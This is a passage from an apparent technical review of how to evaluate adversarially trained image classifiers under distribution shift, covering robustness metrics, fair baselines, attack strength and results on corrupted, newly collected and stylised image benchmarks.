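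3. Choose the settings and the checkpoint of both models without the shifted test set, trying equally many settings for each.
4. Measure both models' clean accuracy on the ordinary test set and on the shifted data, at several severities if possible.
5. Calculate effective and relative robustness.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) defined the two measures in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on shifted data. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy x typically reach. The effective robustness of f is

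$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

If f′ is the model that results from adding worst-case training to f, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method should make both positive.

To find β, Taori and colleagues tested 78 ImageNet models trained without a special focus on robustness. They converted each accuracy a to its logit, log(a/(1 − a)), plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, and fitted a straight line, which becomes a gentle curve when converted back to percentages. The line fitted the rebuilt ImageNet test set almost perfectly, but one set of video frames less well. They warn that on other shifts the baseline may also depend on the type of network. Someone with their own data can fit a curve to ordinary networks of several sizes, but it may be unreliable beyond the accuracies those networks cover.

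In an invented example, the fitted line is logit β(x) = 0.92 logit(x) − 0.53, where x is standard accuracy and β(x) is the predicted accuracy on shifted data. Worst-case training lowers standard accuracy from 76% to 62%. The logit of 0.62 is 0.49, so the line gives a logit of −0.08, or a predicted accuracy of 48%.

| | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 76% | 62% |
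| Accuracy on shifted data | 63% | 51% |
| Shift gap | 13 points | 11 points |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the curve | 63% | 48% |
| Effective robustness | 0 | +3 |
| Relative robustness | | −12 |

The shift gap narrowed and effective robustness is positive, yet the new model makes 12 more mistakes on every 100 shifted images. The two measures fit together as

$$\tau(f')=\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]-\big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))\big]$$

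Based on the curve, the drop in standard accuracy would lower accuracy on the shifted data by 15 points, and worst-case training recovers only 3 of them. An ordinary model with 65% standard accuracy would do as well on the shifted data. It would be better to keep the original model or try a smaller radius. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern on one set of video frames, where the accuracy of adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the curve (effective robustness) but 8.5 points below that of their standard counterparts (relative robustness).

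A larger ordinary network with 80% standard accuracy would reach about 68% on the shifted data, giving it a relative robustness of +5 and an effective robustness of zero. The improvement is real, but someone who had switched to worst-case training and a larger network at the same time, and looked only at relative robustness, would credit the training for a gain that came from the larger network.

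The standard and shifted test sets need to cover the same classes. ObjectNet, a collection of images of household objects, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues calculated standard accuracy on the ImageNet test images from those classes alone. The test sets also need to be large enough to limit sampling error. On one of their video test sets, which has 1,109 images, sampling error can reach about 3 points in either direction, so an effective robustness of +3 could be due to chance.

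### Choosing settings without the target data

Someone who tries ten radii on the shifted test set and reports the best one has tuned on the target data. A reader should suspect this when a paper doesn't explain how it chose the radius, or uses a different radius for each shifted test set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing settings when the training data come from several domains:

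- Training-domain validation holds back some images from every training domain and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one domain, tests on it, and repeats this for each domain. It picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all the domains.
- Test-domain validation uses images from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

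The choice of data used to select settings can create an apparent advantage for one training method. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain, scored 52.0% on this dataset when settings were chosen on validation data from the training domains, against 51.5% for ordinary training. When settings were chosen on target images, the scores were 67.7% and 57.8%.

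Leave-one-domain-out validation looks the most suitable way to choose a radius, because validating on images from the training domains favours a radius that is too small. It works only if the held-out domains differ from the rest in roughly the way the target will. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ordinary training averaged 63.2% accuracy over seven datasets with leave-one-domain-out validation, compared with 66.6% with training-domain validation. More than half of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the averages are 67.6% and 69.1%.

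*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) estimates the leak from target data as accuracy under test-domain validation minus accuracy under ordinary validation. The difference is 2.1 points for ordinary training in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results. Testing on several target domains at once reduces the leak, because one setting can't easily suit them all.

Picking the checkpoint that scores best on the test set inflates its reported accuracy, and the mistake is easy to make because each run produces many checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will on average look about 1.9 points better than it is. The usual sign of this mistake is a reported accuracy that matches the peak of the test curve, with no mention of a validation set.

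### Giving ordinary training a fair chance

A weak baseline makes any new method look better. On Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that random crops, flips and colour changes raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.5% to 46.1%, though both figures have standard errors of about 2 points. If the worst-case method used these augmentations and the baseline did not, it could gain several points even without training on worst-case inputs. A baseline is too weak if it scores below published figures for the same network and data, as in Volpi and colleagues' street-scene experiments.

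Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to prevent this. They compared ordinary training with 13 specialised methods, using the same networks and augmentation for all of them and trying each with 20 random settings per target domain. They ran the study three times, training 58,000 models in total. With training-domain validation, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy. The best specialised method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, averaged 67.5%. No improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen, but CORAL leads by 1.8 points in their leave-one-domain-out results.

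Many of the 13 methods DomainBed tested become ordinary training when a coefficient is set to zero, which makes near-ties likely. DomainBed did not test adversarial training or Volpi and colleagues' simulated domains, so it shows how strong a baseline these two methods have to beat, but not whether they beat it.

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the baseline further by also tuning the length of training and the starting weights, and by averaging the weights over the course of training. These changes raised the accuracy of ordinary training with a ResNet-50 from 64.2% to 68.9% on five of the DomainBed datasets. A method that averages several separately trained networks had added 3.8 points to the old baseline, but it added only 0.4 to the new one.

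Methods differ more when training starts from a large pretrained model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CORAL and ordinary training again scored about the same, at 65.0% and 65.5%, but methods that averaged weights or kept the network close to its pretrained state reached up to 78.1%. The pretrained model scored 71.5% with no further training, so ordinary training had made it worse. A test that starts from such a model should therefore include the untouched model as a second baseline. The 13-point gap between ordinary training and the best method may also be partly due to light tuning of ordinary training. *ERM++*, which tuned ordinary training better, averaged 78.6% with a transformer of the same size, though it started from different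 pretrained weights.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of data types such as video and sound. They describe the gains of eight specialised methods over ordinary training as marginal. That is accurate for sentiment analysis, where the best method beat ordinary training by 1.0 point, but not for diagnosing machine faults, where the best method beat it by 8.3 points (78.2% against 69.9%). No method was consistently best, and one that led on kitchen videos with sound came last on machine faults, below ordinary training.

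A claim that two methods perform equally well needs a margin for how much they can differ and still count as equal, ideally fixed before the experiments. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compared two versions of a method that rescales features, using a margin of ±1 point set at the revision stage. The versions were equivalent on average but not on every dataset. Over 384 runs, the full method had no advantage over ordinary training.

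### Testing several severities

A model that does best under a mild shift may not do best under a slightly stronger one. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained small networks on clean and faintly noisy MNIST digits, then tested them at ten levels of noise. The table includes Mixup and CAD, another method for unseen domains.

| Training | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
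|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

A test at level 4 alone would rank CAD first, but at level 6 Mixup leads by more than 10 points. Li, Hong and colleagues picked these models by their accuracy at level 4, which somewhat inflates the scores in the first column. A single average over all severities can also hide such a reversal. The same applies to attacks of different strengths, so *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

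### Attacks strong enough to find the worst case

Even a user who expects no attacker may want to measure robust accuracy, because it shows whether training produced the stability that the theory relies on. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look higher than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many failures of projected gradient descent to its fixed step size and its loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 can therefore make a fragile model look robust without changing any of its predictions.

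Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any tuning by the user:

1. Projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, and when progress stalls it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
2. The same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
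4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25, and it stays at −0.25 if all three scores are 1,000 times larger.

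An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended taking the best attack for each image. If two attacks each fool half the images, but different halves, robust accuracy is zero, not 50%.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0.00% under another.

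AutoAttack is the same for every model, so a defence can still block it by accident or design. An adaptive attack avoids this because the attacker builds it after studying the finished defence. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, describes a network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running the random search from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. The warning sign was that random search had beaten the gradient-based attacks, which use more information about the model. AutoAttack now prints a warning when the margin exceeds 0.2 points. *RobustBench* also excludes models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because standard attacks are unreliable on them.

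In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They conclude that nobody can automate such attacks. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that even TRADES can hide useful gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. A quick check is to raise ε above half the brightness range, which lets the adversary turn every image grey. If the model still beats guessing, the attack is failing.

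AutoAttack covers only small changes within a norm ball. For rotations and translations, a grid search over angles and offsets is the better test, because Engstrom and colleagues found gradient ascent far too weak at finding the worst cases.

### Numbers to report

- Clean accuracy of both models on the training set, the ordinary test set and the shifted data, with results for each domain and severity.
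- Relative robustness, and effective robustness with the number and type of ordinary models behind the curve.
- The radius, the number of settings tried for each model, and the data used to choose the settings and the checkpoint.
- The number of training runs, the spread between them and the size of each test set.
- Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at several radii, and under an adaptive attack if the method does more than plain adversarial training.

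## Results on corrupted and newly collected images

Adversarial training has done best on noisy and blurred images, and on drawings of objects that a network learned from photographs. It has usually lowered accuracy on foggy images and newly collected photographs. An average over many kinds of shift can hide both results.

### Gains and losses by type of corruption

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares wide residual networks on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, averaging over five severities. The table gives some of the results.

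| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% |
| Motion blur | 80.79% | 80.45% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% |

The accuracy gap between unaltered and corrupted images shrank from 19.0 points to 6.3. Most of this reduction came from a 9.0-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 3.7 points.

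Even this gain depends on the method of averaging. A common alternative, mean corruption error, divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. By that measure, the adversarially trained network was 8% worse than the ordinary one. Its error under changed brightness was 2.6 times as high (13.0% against 5.1%), and this outweighed a near-halving of the error under shot noise.

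### Why resisting small changes helps with noise

The noise in these tests moves an image much further than the adversary does in training, so it isn't obvious why training on small changes should help. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain the connection with a linear classifier. Suppose that an image lies at a distance d from the decision boundary, and that random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

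$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away. A classifier that gets 99% of the noisy copies right can therefore misclassify the image after a change less than a twentieth as large as the noise.

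By the same formula, if adversarial training doubles the distance to the boundary to 0.46, the classifier can withstand noise twice as strong at the same 1% error rate. A slight increase in the size of attack it can resist lets it withstand much larger random changes.

Ford and colleagues measured the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most test images lay close to the relationship that holds for linear models, even though the networks are not linear. They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate in Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is μ, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A classifier therefore cannot resist small attacks on noisy images unless it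 also makes few errors in the noise.

The theorem concerns attacks on noisy images, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained to resist attacks on clean images will make fewer errors in noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks on clean digits but classified noisy digits no better than an ordinarily trained one.

### Why fog and contrast behave differently

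The argument about noise doesn't explain the losses in fog. Yin and colleagues look for an explanation by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. Low-frequency patterns, such as the shading of a sky, change slowly across the picture, while high-frequency patterns, such as edges and fine textures, change within a few pixels. Noise affects all frequencies equally, but photographs consist mostly of low ones, so noise is strongest relative to the photograph at high frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) explains that blur also acts on high frequencies because it weakens edges. Fog and changes in contrast act mainly on low frequencies.

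Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on low frequencies. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies, but more sensitive to the lowest. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network.

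A second experiment produced a similar pattern without adversarial training. It used a network trained and tested with a filter that removed high frequencies from the images. This network was more accurate than the ordinary one under Gaussian blur (89.3% against 72.7%) and shot noise (74.5% against 67.7%), but less accurate in fog (81.9% against 90.0%) and under changed contrast (69.2% against 82.3%). This is good evidence that relying on low frequencies is enough to cause the trade-off.

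Training on noise that resembles fog does not necessarily make a network more accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy in the densest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network trained in the ordinary way. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than low frequencies, which carry most of the picture.

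The explanation fits the results for contrast less well than those for fog. Averaged over severities, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on images with corrupted contrast, less than the 9.0 points on unaltered images, so the general loss of accuracy could account for the drop. The harm is clearest at the highest severity, where Ford and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 85.7% for an ordinary one.

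Training on a varied set of transformations avoided most of the trade-off. AutoAugment is a mixture of image operations that its designers tuned for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because they overlap with the test corruptions. The network trained with the remaining operations averaged 86.1% accuracy on the corruptions, 5.2 points above the adversarially trained one. It reached 94.6% in fog and did worse than the ordinarily trained network only on pixelated images.

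### A smaller radius works better

Many early tests on corrupted images used published networks whose training radius had been chosen to defend against attackers. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied the radius. A ResNet-18 with standard training averaged about 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training at the usual radius of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, while training at 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. As the radius grows, the loss of clean accuracy eventually cancels the benefit, as it did in Yi and colleagues' tests of several radii.

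The next table gives their best result for each method. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth ImageNet class. The Euclidean version of adversarial training limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
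| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Random noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| The same, with RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a small radius raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 9 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points. Accuracy on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes still fell, even at the best radius. A single-step attack is reliable at such a small radius, so training took 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training. On the larger images of ImageNet-100, the gain was less than a point.

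Training with random noise did better than adversarial training on both datasets, but the comparison favours it because the test corruptions also include noise. AugMix, which avoids that overlap, did better still. RLAT, Kireev and colleagues' own method, applies worst-case changes to the outputs of several layers inside the network. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by another 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet-100, but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 1.3 points. Kireev and colleagues chose each method's settings on the test corruptions, though they report the same results when using separate validation corruptions.

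Training on small worst-case changes helped with corruptions far larger than the training radius. The best Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, and the corruptions move images about ten times as far or more. The guarantees for a ball around the training data therefore can't explain the gain. The gradient penalty that approximates adversarial training at very small radii can't explain it either, since Kireev and colleagues found that training with such a penalty had only a limited effect.

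They also found a weakness in training on random noise. In an image with thousands of pixels, noise of a fixed strength almost always moves the image the same distance, so the network is trained only at that distance. A network trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at nearly that noise level and a higher loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training did not have this problem because it can use changes of any size within a set radius. Leaving half the images unaltered also fixed the problem, raising the noise-trained network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

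Adversarial training can also make a network's confidence more accurate. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a network that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. Training at 1/255 reduced this error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 16.6% to 10.8%. On ImageNet-100, however, the per-pixel version increased it from 10.0% to 12.4%.

Scores on corrupted ImageNet images are comparable only if the networks were tested on the same files. Ford and colleagues tested one network, trained on images with random noise, on the most severe level of Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they applied the noise directly and 10% accurate on the public benchmark's files, which JPEG compression had altered slightly.

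### Video frames and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including natural and artificial shifts, to see whether robustness methods also help with unmodified photographs.

Adversarial training came closest to helping on two sets of video frames. Each test uses one frame and up to ten neighbours on either side, which look almost the same to a person. The model gets credit only if it classifies all of them correctly. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 of relative robustness. On YTBB-Robust, the averages were +4.9 and −0.7. Both relative robustness figures are for models based on ResNet-50.

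Adversarial training lowered these models' average accuracy on both sets, although this test should suit it unusually well. The test uses the worst of several small changes, much as an adversary would.

Taori and colleagues found little effective robustness on newly collected images. They tested models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set (ImageNetV2), ObjectNet, and single frames from the two video collections. On ImageNetV2, models with robustness training lay close to the same line as ordinary models. A few adversarially trained models rose above the line on YTBB frames, where the line fits less well.

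Performance on corruptions also only weakly predicted performance on new photographs. Among models with robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. The correlation between resistance to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. The 2026 results of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, described earlier, suggest that newer methods have not changed this.

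ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, was an exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points on it, so the model was less sensitive to the shift and more accurate on the shifted images. An AdvProp model reached 57.8% accuracy, the highest of any model trained without extra data. Yi and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this dataset, so the gain must have another cause.

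### The same division in newer networks

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, found a similar division between changes of style and other shifts. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models, including transformers and modern convolutional networks. The table compares adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 with ordinary training and with pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a transformer (ViT-B). All figures are percentages. For ImageNet-C, the figure is 100 minus the mean corruption error relative to AlexNet, not an accuracy.

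| Test set | ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | Adversarial | Pre-trained | ViT-B, ordinary | Adversarial | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.8 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 75.8 | 73.4 | 84.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 73.9 |
| ObjectNet (new backgrounds and angles) | 26.3 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 36.6 | 12.2 | 54.6 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 44.5 |
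| ImageNet-V (unusual viewpoints) | 19.9 | 11.5 | 24.5 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 53.2 | 38.8 | 59.6 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 32.8 | 50.7 | 56.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 21.5 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 10.9 | 22.2 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 38.2 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

Adversarial training improved both networks' performance on the three sets that change the style of the image. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on shape than on texture. Their explanation is consistent with the frequency results, since a drawing keeps an object's outline but not its texture. Adversarial training worsened performance on images of objects seen from odd angles, where shape is less useful.

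Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy separates this effect from the loss of clean accuracy. A normally trained ResNet-101 scores 77.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B. The ConvNeXt-B leads by 18.1 points on ImageNet-R and 17.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, but trails by 2.6 on ObjectNet and 0.8 on ImageNetV2. Part of its lead may come from its more modern design.

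The transformer's average score over the benchmark's ten test sets rose from 35.8% to 39.1%, whereas the ConvNeXt-B's fell from 49.3% to 42.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples served as extra data for the transformer, a type of network that makes few built-in assumptions about images. The gain may also be due to a weak baseline, since the same transformer reached 83.6% on ImageNet, instead of 75.8%, after self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from images without labels.

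ImageNet-A scores can mislead for a different reason. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on it. Almost any different network would score higher, so the 2.6% scored by an adversarially trained ResNet-50 is not clear evidence that the training helped. With a wider version of the network, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 16.3% to 3.4%.

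### The shift gap in clean and robust accuracy

Anyone who expects both attackers and changing conditions needs to know how well a network resists attacks on shifted images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this for 706 models, almost all adversarially trained, using 23 dataset shifts across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 tests cover 15 corruptions and four newly collected or restyled test sets, and the overall score weights the two groups equally.

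The table shows three CIFAR-10 models, with attacks of up to 8/255. BDM, the top-ranked method on the ordinary test set, adds images from a diffusion model to the training data. The last row shows a small network trained with a single-step attack.

| Model | Clean, ordinary test set | Clean, shifted | Gap | Robust, ordinary test set | Robust, shifted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, large network | 93.2% | 76.0% | 17.2 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 |
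| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 18.4 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 21.0 |
| Single-step | 83.3% | 64.9% | 18.4 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 |

The clean gap hardly differs between the three models, but the robust gap is 8.3 points wider for the best model than for the worst. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on the ordinary test set brings diminishing returns under shift. That is right in absolute terms, but the best model kept a larger share of its robust accuracy than the worst (63% against 58%), so its larger loss in points partly reflects its higher starting accuracy.

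Some losses were also much larger than the average. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 points on average, but by 30 points in fog, 32 under changed contrast and 38 on renditions. One method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9.

Networks designed for corrupted images do well on shifted data but poorly under attack. CARD-Deck, then first in RobustBench's ranking for corruptions, scored 96.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% on shifted ones, well above BDM. Under attack, it scored 1.0% on the ordinary test set and 0.5% on shifted data. A user who faced no attackers but chose a model by its robust accuracy would have lost 7.5 points of accuracy on shifted images.

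### How far the ordinary test set predicts the shifted one

For most of these shifts, a straight line predicts a model's robust accuracy on shifted data from its robust accuracy on the ordinary test set. A separate line predicts clean accuracy on shifted data from clean accuracy on the ordinary test set. Li, Wang and colleagues found that these lines usually explain more than 90% of the variation between models. On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy on the ordinary test set barely predicts robust accuracy after a shift.

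Adversarial training strengthens the relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy under many corruptions. Clean accuracy explained almost none of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among ordinary CIFAR-10 models, but about 80% of it among adversarially trained ones. This is probably because noise lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks by very different amounts, while adversarial training consistently limits the loss.

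The lines also give a rough upper limit for current methods. A line through only the top and bottom models in the table has a slope of about 0.70, so each extra point of robust accuracy on the ordinary test set corresponds to about 0.70 points on shifted data. A perfect score on the ordinary test set would then correspond to about 65% on shifted data. In the full analysis, the limit is 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. For ImageNet images in fog, the slope is only about 0.1. These limits are extrapolated well beyond any existing model, and models trained in a new way could fall off the line.

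The line that predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy fits less well for noise, fog, contrast, renditions and ImageNet-A. The fit weakens further when the analysis leaves out the poorer models, so predictions are least reliable among the strong models that a user would want to choose between. More training data raised models above the line, and transformers were also above it. Most of the advanced augmentation methods raised accuracy under shift but left it below what the line predicted from ordinary accuracy.

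### Adversarially trained networks as starting points

A network that does poorly on new data may still be a good starting point for further training. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted ImageNet networks to 12 other classification tasks, such as recognising aircraft or types of food. Unlike the tests above, this adaptation uses labelled examples from the new task.

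When they adapted each network by freezing it and training only a new final layer on its features, adversarially trained networks did better on all 12 tasks, by 5.2 points on average. The gain was 21.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on CIFAR-10, but less than a quarter of a point on three tasks. When they instead retrained the whole network, the average gain shrank to about 0.8 points.

| Task | Frozen features, ordinary | Frozen features, adversarial | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, adversarial |
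|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

Adversarially trained networks transferred better despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Among equally robust networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet transferred better. Salman and colleagues infer that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but reduces accuracy.

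With a Euclidean limit, the best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth as large for most other tasks. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, so a network that ignores fine detail loses little. Distinguishing aircraft, however, depends on small features that training with a large radius teaches the network to ignore. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other tasks' images to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the effect of the radius became much more similar across tasks.

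Adversarially trained networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs. A network trained with a small perturbation radius is worth trying for someone with a few labelled images from the target distribution, especially if there is too little data or computation to retrain the whole network.

### Larger and more varied training data

Pre-training on more images beat both ordinary and adversarial training in every row of the ARES-Bench table. On Stylized-ImageNet, adversarial training still beat pre-training by 0.3 to 3.9 points in the other networks that Liu and colleagues trained both ways.

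Combining adversarial training with pre-training on extra data is difficult. Liu and colleagues started adversarial training from Swin-B, a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K with a clean accuracy of 85.1%. Adversarial training reduced this to 77.5%, less than a percentage point above the same network trained adversarially from scratch. Starting from CLIP's image network gave 69.0% clean accuracy, compared with 74.7% when starting from scratch. Adversarial training seems to overwrite much of what the network learned from the extra data.

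In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that training on extra data was the only approach that increased effective robustness on several natural shifts, but even very large datasets helped only slightly on new photographs. On ImageNetV2, the best model trained on extra data reduced the expected drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. More data did not guarantee an improvement, since two models trained on the same 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.2 points.

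Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept under shift. A large CLIP model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, kept 93.8% under natural shifts but only 67.6% under artificial ones such as blur, noise and altered textures. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose ImageNet accuracy was only 44.3%, kept 38.8% and 64.7% respectively. Part of CLIP's advantage may be that its training data already contain many drawings and unusual views, which would make these tests less of a shift for it.

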